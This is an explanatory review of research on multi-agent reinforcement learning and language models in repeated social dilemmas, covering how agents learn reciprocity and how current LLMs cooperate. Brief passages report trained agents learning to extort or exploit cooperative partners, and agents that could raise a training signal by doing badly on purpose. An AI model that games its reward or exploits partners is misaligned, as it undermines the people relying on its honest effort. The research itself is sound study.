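*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that a fairness preference can change a selfish partner. Two learners played a long repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperated lost 1 point and the partner gained 2. Each learner had a strategy based on the previous round and kept trying small changes to it. A selfish learner accepted any change that raised its own payoff. A learner with a fairness preference usually accepted changes that raised the total payoff when the two players' payoffs were close, and changes that narrowed the gap when they were far apart.

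Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of 100,000 runs. When a learner with the two aims replaced one of them, most pairs ended up cooperating, even when both players started by always defecting. In that case their payoffs were equal but low, so the learner with the two aims tried to raise the total and sometimes cooperated. If it then earned less than its partner, it favoured changes that closed the gap, which made its cooperation more conditional. Eventually its strategy made cooperation the selfish partner's best reply.

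The learner needs a lot of information for this, because it has to work out how each possible change in its strategy would affect both players' payoffs. It also has to accept losses at first. McAvoy and colleagues then let players switch between the two ways of learning based on the payoffs each had produced. Selfish learning became less common if players switched rarely, but it prevailed if they switched about as often as they adjusted their strategies. An owner who judged an agent on its first few games might therefore replace it with a selfish one before its partner had learned to cooperate.

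## Can selfish agents learn to reciprocate without sharing rewards?

Random reward sharing and fairness preferences both change the rewards an agent trains on. A designer could instead keep the rewards unchanged and write reciprocity into the agent as a rule, or train the agent so that it can discover that its partner responds to its behaviour.

### Switching between two policies

Tit-for-tat is easy to program when cooperating is a single move, but no single move counts as cooperation in a game like the orchard. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by training two complete policies. Agents that trained on the sum of both players' rewards produced a cooperative policy, and agents that trained on their own rewards produced a defecting one. The finished agent starts with the cooperative policy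 and switches as follows:

1. When its partner does something the cooperative policy would not have done, the agent simulates the game many times from that point, with the partner's actual action and with the cooperative one. It adds the partner's average gain to a running debit.
2. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent follows the defecting policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
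3. The agent then returns to the cooperative policy, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

In the running example, B gains 1 point by defecting once against a cooperator. A round of mutual defection then gives B 2 points less than mutual cooperation would, so one round of punishment is enough to outweigh the gain.

The researchers tested the agent in Coins and in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the players do best together if neither scores. The table gives the results for Coins.

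| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Switching agent | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Grim trigger did no better than constant defection because it treated any unexpected action as defection. Two agents can cooperate equally well in different ways, for example by taking different paths to the same coin. The switching agent tolerates such differences because it bases its response on how much the partner gained.

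Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish agents in Coins against fixed partners. The new agents learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but they cooperated with the switching agent, and both players then earned more than when the fixed partner always defected.

This method still relies on reward sharing, because it trains the cooperative policy on summed rewards. It adds a rule for when to use that policy. The rule assumes that both players have compatible ideas of cooperation. If they could divide the gains in several reasonable ways, the agent might punish a partner for choosing a different division from its own.

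### Judging a partner by results alone

Simulating the game at every turn takes a lot of computation, and an agent can't do it if it doesn't see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, kept the two policies but used a simpler test. Their agent cooperates as long as its own average reward stays above a threshold, which lies between what it would earn with a cooperator and what it would earn with a defector.

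In the game Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point and mature fish 3. Fish mature as they swim across, so an agent cooperates by letting the young ones go. An agent using the threshold rule kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting it, even though it saw only its own catch.

The rule works less well when rewards depend on luck. In a risky version of Pong, a player who conceded a point had a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing. The average loss was still 2, but an agent could concede many points before its score fell.

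| | Ordinary Pong: threshold rule | Ordinary Pong: simulated debit | Risky Pong: threshold rule | Risky Pong: simulated debit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against a defector, compared with defecting too | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

In the risky game, a partner did better by defecting against the threshold rule, at least in matches of 1,000 steps. Over a long enough match, the luck would average out.

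Luck can also make the agent blame an innocent partner. In an example from Peysakhovich and Lerer, a person divides some money by choosing which of two dice to roll, one that usually gives an even split and one that usually gives an uneven split. If the person chooses the fairer die but rolls an uneven split, an agent that looks only at results will count this as defection. Human participants in an earlier experiment made a similar mistake, paying more attention to the roll than to the choice of die.

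Another weakness of an average is that it reacts more slowly to defection the longer the agents have cooperated. In the running game, suppose A's threshold is 2.7 points per round and both agents have cooperated for 100 rounds. (This example isn't from the paper.) It then takes 12 defections in a row by B to bring A's average below 2.7. After 1,000 cooperative rounds, it takes 112. To win A back, B has to cooperate while A defects, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

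### Shaping how a partner learns

An ordinary selfish learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that assumes the partner is learning too. If θ_A and θ_B are the parameters of the two agents' policies, an ordinary learner adjusts θ_A to raise its expected reward V_A(θ_A, θ_B). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

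V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B),

where Δθ_B is the change that B would make in its next step of selfish learning. That change depends on A's policy. If A rewards cooperation, B's next step will be towards cooperation, which benefits A. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while two ordinary learners usually learned to defect.

LOLA needs the partner's parameters or an estimate of them. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, but *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when the partner also uses LOLA.

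*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for access to the partner's internal workings. The agent plays a series of games with a partner that learns between them. It remembers the earlier games and trains on its total reward from the whole series, so it can learn by ordinary trial and error which actions make the partner more useful to it later.

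However, these agents first learned to extort ordinary learners into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extortioners met, they learned to cooperate, because each made it worthwhile for the other to cooperate more.

Cooperation therefore depended on the mix of partners. In groups with both ordinary learners and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another, even if they started by always defecting. In groups of only learning-aware agents, everyone defected, because without ordinary learners to observe, an agent couldn't find out that its behaviour changes what others learn.

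Meulemans and colleagues use the same idea to explain LOLA. When a LOLA agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the partner it imagines still behaves much like the real one, which is trying to shape the agent in turn. When it looks many steps ahead, the imagined partner becomes an ordinary learner that the agent can extort. If both agents look many steps ahead, they try to extort each other and both earn little.

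The method also worked in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of the river game where agents can briefly freeze each other. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less than agents trained by earlier methods. They still took advantage of ordinary learners by leaving them more of the cleaning, though the ordinary learners also earned more with them than with agents trained by earlier methods.

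### Selfish training with varied partners

Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation with a simpler setup that had no separate class of ordinary learners. Each agent remembered the whole match and trained only on its own reward. It played half its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

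Because the fixed strategies varied so much, the agents learned to identify an opponent's strategy and adapt to it within the match. Adapting in this way made them vulnerable to extortion. When the researchers froze one adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two such extortioners then made each other more cooperative. With everything combined in one training pool, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another.

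When the researchers told agents who their opponent was, cooperation collapsed. An agent that knows who its opponent is doesn't need to adapt to the opponent's moves, so the opponent can't influence it by changing them. Baker's agents also needed uncertainty about their partners, but that uncertainty was about how much reward they shared. The agents in this experiment shared no reward, so it is the most direct evidence that selfish agents can learn to reciprocate without sharing.

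The evidence comes from one simple game, and the result was not completely stable. In a test with one of the two learning methods, some pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation and later returned to defection. The agents are also selfish towards anyone who doesn't reciprocate. They learn the best reply to a fixed opponent, which means exploiting one that always cooperates.

Understanding a partner doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to cooperate. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), agents estimated during play how cooperative and how reciprocal their partners were. This raised cooperation modestly, but the weight that agents gave to the partner's outcome had a much larger effect. The agents in the experiment by Weis and colleagues gave no weight to their partners' outcomes, and cooperated because doing so earned them more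 reward over many matches.

### Advantage Alignment

LOLA becomes impractical for large models because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a small change in ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent would expect on average. Ordinary learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage with

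A's advantage now + βγ × (A's recent advantages) × (B's advantage now).

Each part has a separate job:

- A's advantage now is the usual selfish term.
- A's recent advantages are a sum over earlier rounds in which older rounds count for less. This sum shows whether the match has been going well for A.
- B's advantage now shows whether the current round is turning out well or badly for B.
- β sets the strength of the added term, and γ, which is slightly below 1, discounts the future.

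If A has been doing well, the product is positive for actions that help B, so A learns to repeat them. If A has been doing badly, the product is positive for actions that hurt B.

In the running game, this produces tit-for-tat. (The calculation is an illustration.) Suppose both agents still choose at random, so each averages 2 points per round. Cooperating costs A half a point compared with its average and gives B 1.5 points more than B's average. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and counting only the previous round and immediate points, A's training signal for cooperating is:

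| Previous round | A's points compared with its average | Signal for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +1 | +0.7 |
| Only B cooperated | +2 | +1.9 |
| Only A cooperated | −2 | −2.9 |
| Both defected | −1 | −1.7 |

Ordinary selfish learning would give −0.5 in every row. With the added term, A learns to cooperate after B cooperates and defect after B defects.

The method still involves some reward sharing. Each agent keeps its own reward, but its training also uses the partner's advantage, which is calculated from the partner's rewards. In effect, agent A weights agent B's results positively while the match is going well for A and negatively when it is going badly. By contrast, training on summed rewards gives the partner's results a constant weight.

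Agents trained this way learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In a bargaining game, they cooperated with each other, and a constant defector couldn't exploit them. In the same game, selfish learners exploited agents trained on summed rewards. Duque and colleagues also tested the method in Commons Harvest, where five copies of the trained agent shared an orchard with two greedy pickers. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a standard exploitative agent scores 1, their agents scored 1.63 and no other method scored above 0.94. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, as was standard for the test, so they don't show how reliable the training is.

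For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula with one added term for every other agent. These terms all contain the same sum of A's recent advantages, so if C exploits A, the formula pushes A to hurt B as well as C.

### Language models that reciprocate

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models and made two main changes to stabilise training. They had the model play half of the games against an earlier version of itself. They also compared each game with others with the same hands, so that an unlucky hand didn't count as a bad result.

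They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct eight times in Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game where selfish agents had exploited agents trained on summed rewards. The table gives average points per round.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocating | Reciprocating | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocating | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocating | Trained on summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |
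| Trained on summed rewards | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Against a selfish partner, the reciprocating agents scored only 1.3 points less than if they had also been selfish. The selfish partner gained just 2.5 points against them, compared with 23.1 against agents trained on summed rewards. In one match, a reciprocating agent answered a greedy request by being greedy itself, then cooperated again when its partner did.

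The reciprocating agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. The advantage was clearer in a simpler bargaining game without messages, where they earned 134 points and the cooperator earned 102.7. They had learned to withhold cooperation from partners that exploit them, but they did not always treat other partners fairly.

The researchers then froze the reciprocating agents and trained new selfish agents against them. The new agents learned to cooperate, whereas the same kind of training had taught a selfish agent to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. This test matters more than the matches with selfish agents that had already finished training, because an agent still in training can adapt to exploit weaknesses.

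Without the added term, agents trained against earlier versions of themselves still became selfish. Those earlier versions were probably much less varied than the random strategies that Weis and colleagues used. Prompting the model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two bargaining games, where the model had to recognise greed and decide how to respond.

The method has several limitations:

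- Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in selfish play. If those two pairs earned 27.5 points each, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. The average of 41.6 therefore combines a strategy that works well with training that sometimes fails.
- All three attempts to train a model from another family, Olmo3 7B Instruct, broke down. After about 400 steps, the model's answers became malformed. The researchers had kept the settings they used for Qwen, so better settings might help.
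- β needs careful tuning. If it is too low, agents stay selfish. If it is too high, they can strengthen the added term by doing badly on purpose, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.
- Training requires the other agent's advantages, and therefore its rewards. The finished model doesn't need them, but two companies with competing agents might not want to train them together on this basis.

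### Estimating the partner's reward from one's own

Morri and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need the partner's rewards even during training. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation starts from an agent's own value function, Q, which estimates the future reward from each combination of its own action and its partner's. The agent also learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action it might take. It then swaps the roles and uses the same value function to estimate how the partner will do:

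value of cooperating or defecting = Q(own action, partner's response) ± α × Q(partner's response, own action).

The agent learns a cooperative policy with a plus sign and, with a minus sign, a hostile policy that lowers the partner's estimated reward.

In a single round of the running game, the plus sign makes cooperating A's best choice whatever B does, provided α is above 1/3, the same threshold as for ordinary reward sharing. The agent is effectively sharing an estimated reward, and on its own the cooperative policy is just as easy to exploit, as the earlier results against a selfish learner showed.

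The condition comes from a switching rule similar to Lerer and Peysakhovich's. After each move, the agent compares the value it got with the value it would expect from a partner that followed its own cooperative policy. It adds any shortfall to a running total and subtracts any surplus, but the total can't fall below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then starts again. Because of the floor at zero, a partner can't build up a surplus and then use it to offset a long run of defections, as it could with the threshold on average reward.

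Morri and colleagues tested the method in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, CleanUp-Lite and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players earn that amount. Otherwise, both earn the lower number, with 2 added for the player who named it and 2 subtracted for the other. The pair does best when both say 10, but each can gain by naming a slightly lower number than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to say 2.

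When agents with the cooperative policy played copies of themselves, they reached the best possible total in the three simple games, including versions with unequal payoffs. Agents trained with QMIX, a method that uses their combined reward, fell short in all three. In CleanUp-Lite, the QMIX agents earned a high total but divided it very unequally, while agents trained with the new method earned the highest total and divided it evenly.

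This comparison doesn't show that estimated rewards are better than shared ones. QMIX was the only baseline that trained on combined rewards, and it must have failed because of how it learns, since combined rewards make cooperating the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

The more useful test paired the switching agent with PPO, a standard selfish learning method. The table gives the pair's total reward per round.

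| | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with a pre-trained switching agent | PPO with a switching agent that is still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The PPO agents learned to cooperate even when the switching agent was learning at the same time. The switching agent had no access to their rewards, so its owner could train it without the other owner's help.

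Switching was less useful in CleanUp-Lite. Two PPO agents earned a total of 14. A PPO agent earned 16 with a switching partner and 18 with one that always used the cooperative policy, though results varied so much between runs that these differences may be due to chance. The switching agent attacked its partner about twice as often as the purely cooperative agent did. PPO cleaned more in response, but the attacks also froze it, and while frozen it could neither clean nor pick apples.

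The method requires both agents to have the same actions and play by the same rules, since otherwise swapping their roles would make little sense. The agent also has to see the whole game and its partner's moves. So far, the method works only for two players. With one partner, the agent knows who caused a shortfall and whom to punish. If sixteen agents shared a computing budget and one agent's jobs started to take longer, it would first have to find out which of the other fifteen was responsible.

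## Do current language models cooperate conditionally?

Most language models that researchers have tested cooperate conditionally when they play repeatedly with the same partner. They cooperate much less when partners change, and adding one sentence to the prompt can make the same model cooperate with everyone or with nobody. Piche and colleagues trained models to reciprocate, but the experiments below used models as their developers released them.

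### How often and how conditionally

A model's overall cooperation rate doesn't reliably show whether it cooperates conditionally, because the rate also depends on its partners. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates 100% of the time with a constant cooperator and 10% of the time with a constant defector. It is more useful to compare how often a model cooperates just after its partner has cooperated with how often it does so just after its partner has defected. Wolfe and Plotkin use the difference between these two rates as the degree of reciprocity.

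In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) measured both rates for 25 models from seven developers. The models played 38 games, ten of which tested cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public-goods games. They played against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defect, and 16 mostly cheaper models also played one another. The table shows seven of the 25 models.

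| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Degree of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 0.63 |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |
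| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ministral 14B cooperated about equally often, but Haiku responded far more to what its partner did. None of the 25 models came close to cooperating unconditionally. The highest rate of cooperation after a defection was Ministral's, at 24.1%.

Affonso sorted the models into types by these two rates. Ten models, including all six Claude models, were strict reciprocators, which cooperated more than 60% of the time after their partner cooperated and less than 10% after it defected. Three Gemini 3 models were "grudge-holders", which almost never cooperated after a defection. Eight models reciprocated moderately or weakly, three defected whatever their partner did, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often with partners that had just defected.

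Strict reciprocators and grudge-holders are hard to tell apart. GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 1.5% of defections, less often than Gemini 3 Pro, yet Affonso counts it as a strict reciprocator. A rate near zero fits tit-for-tat and grim trigger equally well, so distinguishing them would require checking whether the model resumes cooperating once its partner does.

In the running game, 17 of the 25 models would give a selfish partner a reason to cooperate, because their degree of reciprocity is above one third. This is only a rough guide, because the rates combine ten games with different payoffs.

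The gap between the most and least cooperative models is also partly due to their partners. Nine of the more expensive models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, once per strategy in each game. Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in 50%. After the first round, Opus cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku 37%. If half of the moves Opus responded to had been defections, it would have cooperated only about 49% of the time, judging by how often it cooperated after each kind of move. That would shrink the gap from 32 points to 12. The models caused some of the difference in their partners' behavior themselves, since strategies like tit-for-tat return cooperation. GPT-5 Nano, however, would have scored close to zero with any mix of partners.

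### Changes between generations

The next table compares small models from OpenAI and Google, which all took part in the same set of matches.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
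| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |

GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated less than GPT-4o Mini, mainly because it didn't cooperate with defectors, which made it harder to exploit. GPT-5 Mini cooperated with almost no one. Google's small models, by contrast, went from defecting nearly all the time to reciprocating strongly.

Neither trend held for every model. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7% compared with 56.2%). Upgrading an agent from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5 Mini would have replaced a model that usually returned cooperation with one that defected against cooperators nine times out of ten. Developers have since released successors to these models, and the table gives little reason to assume they behave the same way.

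### Do models respond to incentives?

A conditional cooperator should also consider how likely another round is and how much payoff it gives up by cooperating. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models from 2024 and 2025. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times what it would do after each possible outcome of the previous round, rather than watching the models play. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model chose to cooperate.

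| Model | After mutual cooperation | After its partner exploited it | After it exploited its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 49 |

This method shows how a model would respond to events that might never come up in a match. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 always defected right after its partner had exploited it, but it was still easy to exploit because it always went back to cooperating after a round of mutual defection. Against a constant defector, it would therefore cooperate every other round. The defector would alternate between earning 5 and 1, an average of 3, which is the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, constant defection is slightly better than mutual cooperation whenever the match might end.

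Pal and colleagues then told the models that the match had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less when the match was more likely to end, as theory suggests. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama didn't change their strategies.

A model can keep the same strategy at every setting and still be in equilibrium. With these payoffs, grim trigger is in equilibrium if the continuation probability is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, and the test never went below that. Llama played grim trigger throughout, so its strategy was always in equilibrium. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 changed their strategies in the expected direction, but neither model's strategy was in equilibrium. Claude's wasn't either, for the reason just described.

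In another test, the benefit of cooperating stayed at 10 points while the cost rose from 0 to 10. A player who always defected against Claude's strategy would average 5 points plus the cost, compared with 10 for mutual cooperation. Defecting therefore earns more once the cost is above 5, but Claude kept the same strategy up to a cost of 9. GPT-5 cooperated less as the cost rose and came close to always defecting when it was very high. GPT-4o switched from win-stay lose-shift to grim trigger, which remained an equilibrium strategy at most costs.

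The models also played one another for exactly ten rounds. A selfish agent should defect in round ten, whatever it believes about its partner, but only GPT-5 did. The other four models cooperated in every round.

Some newer models defect in the last round. In Affonso's matches, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, about as often as in round nine. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that its written reasoning mentioned fairness even at the end. But the model may just not have taken into account that round ten was the last.

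### Wording, units and habit

Pal and colleagues also tested adding one sentence to the prompt. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost always. "Maximize your own number of points" had nearly the same effect on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although an agent often earns more in a long repeated game by reciprocating. "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate unconditionally. An owner who wants a kind or ambitious agent could therefore write an instruction that accidentally stops it from cooperating conditionally.

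In computer tournaments limited to the five models' strategies, Claude's won 12 of 15 contests. Most of the strategies began by cooperating, so the results are weak evidence of how Claude would do among defectors.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with both language models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even in hostile conditions, where cooperating badly hurt their results. The result does not hold for OpenAI's later GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini, which almost never cooperated in Affonso's matches.

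Even the units of the payoffs can affect whether language models cooperate. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the best choices unchanged. They ran 10,000 ten-round matches in five languages, each between two copies of the same model. They told each copy, in one line, that it was either cooperative or selfish.

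| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |

GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok defected more when the payoffs were tiny, while Qwen cooperated slightly more. When every payoff was 1 or less, calling the models selfish in the prompt had the opposite of the intended effect, and all five cooperated more often. Qwen and Grok did so at every payoff scale.

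Han and colleagues don't explain why. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, so some models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police, which isn't what the researchers meant.

The same study found that a model's next move generally depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. This seems to conflict with the strong reciprocity that Affonso measured, but differences between the experiments could explain it. A model told that it is selfish may repeat its previous move whatever its partner does. When two copies of one model play each other, their moves also tend to be similar, which makes it harder to separate the influence of a model's own previous move from that of its partner's.

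Han and colleagues also compared each player's ten moves with four classic strategies. When tit-for-tat was the closest strategy, the moves still differed from all four about 95% of the time. A model that looks like a tit-for-tat player on average may therefore not follow tit-for-tat in any particular match.

### Reputation and facial expressions

Models can also respond to what they hear about a partner before the match. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, by de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), reports experiments in which models played 20 rounds against scripted partners. The researchers varied three things:

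- The prompt described the partner as cooperative or competitive, or said that nothing was known about it.
- The partner played either an extortionate or a generous strategy of the zero-determinant kind.
- After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face. A cooperative partner showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the model, while a competitive partner did the reverse. Other partners kept a neutral face.

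The first experiment compared three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with people who had played the same game. Averaged over the models and the people, players cooperated 74% of the time with generous partners and much less with extortionate ones. They cooperated 59% of the time with partners that had a good reputation and 33% with those that had a bad one. Facial expressions had a smaller effect, with 55% cooperation for friendly ones and 44% for competitive ones.

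The partner's strategy explained much more of the variation in each model's behaviour than in people's. This may be partly because repeated runs of one model resemble one another more than different people do. GPT-4o also relied heavily on reputation and was slower than the other two models to revise its first impression.

Against the extortionate partners, the models would have scored higher by always cooperating, since a scripted partner never lowers its demands.

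De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does, so a partner's reputation or expression should make no difference. The older models still failed to cooperate consistently, which suggests that some of their apparent reciprocity was a tendency to match friendly or hostile signals.

Newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated almost all the time in the harmony game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they based their choices mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation, and expressions mattered only in some conditions. Their behavior in the last round of a match ranged from continued cooperation to regular defection.

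### Four ways of supporting cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile, using the same models and games for each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the smaller Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted every model to maximise its own points.

The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a traveler's dilemma with numbers from 2 to 5, and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with the other, who then decides whether to share the proceeds. When a game lasted one round and had nothing in place to support cooperation, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

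The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- Repetition. The same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round, and saw the moves from the previous three rounds.
- Reputation. Players met new partners each round and saw how those partners had recently behaved. In an extended version, they also saw the histories of the partners' earlier partners.
- Mediation. Each player could let a mediator choose for it, and everyone knew the mediator's plan in advance.
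- Contracts. Players could agree on payments that depended on their moves.

In the running game, a mediator might cooperate conditionally on behalf of both agents. It would promise to cooperate for both if both delegate to it, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 points by delegating too and at most 1 otherwise. If B doesn't delegate, A does as well by delegating as by defecting itself.

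A contract might make any defector give the other agent 2 points. If B cooperated, A would then get 3 points by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If B defected, A would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Like reward exchange with enough sharing, this contract makes cooperation A's best choice whatever B does.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Zero means they earned only what everyone gets from mutual defection, and 100% means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated.

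| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Extended reputation | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In theory, each mechanism can support full cooperation, so the large differences in results come from how the models used them. Contracts and mediation worked best, but they are weaker evidence that the models themselves cooperate conditionally, because a good contract makes a condition unnecessary and a mediator applies the condition for the models. Repetition and reputation, by contrast, require the models to respond to what others have done.

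The models had to design the contracts and mediators themselves. Each made a proposal, and a vote decided which to use. A single good proposal was often enough. In the public-goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation a best choice whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, and most models' proposals succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time.

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was good. Under mediation, GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible gain, compared with more than 85% for Claude and both versions of Gemini.

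With contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public-goods game, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets if everybody contributes. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's score varied greatly over only three repetitions, so one bad contract may explain the low average, but the result shows that an agent can lose by signing an agreement meant to support cooperation.

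The researchers also simulated owners who gradually switched to the models that earned more. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the population reached 99% to 100% of the possible gain. Without a mechanism, the gain fell from 7% to 2% because the more cooperative models disappeared. The simulation started with only these six models, and none was built to exploit others.

### When partners change

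The drop from 59% with repetition to 32% or less with reputation matters in practice because many agents will rarely meet the same partner twice. The models punished defection but didn't reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

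This pattern can gradually reduce cooperation across a whole group, because agents that punish a defector then look like defectors. The extended histories contained the information needed to recognise a justified refusal, yet the models cooperated even less when given them. The models may have had trouble interpreting the longer record.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler reputation system, the models also scored lower when the game was more likely to continue. Their average score was 1.54 when the continuation probability was 70% and 1.32 when it was 90%. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point in this game, and mutual cooperation gives each player 2. A longer future should raise scores, because it makes a good reputation more valuable. In the repeated game with a fixed partner, changing the probability made little difference.

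Tewolde and colleagues let the models judge reputations for themselves. They leave for future work a system with explicit rules for which actions earn a good or bad reputation. Such a system could spare models from interpreting long histories.

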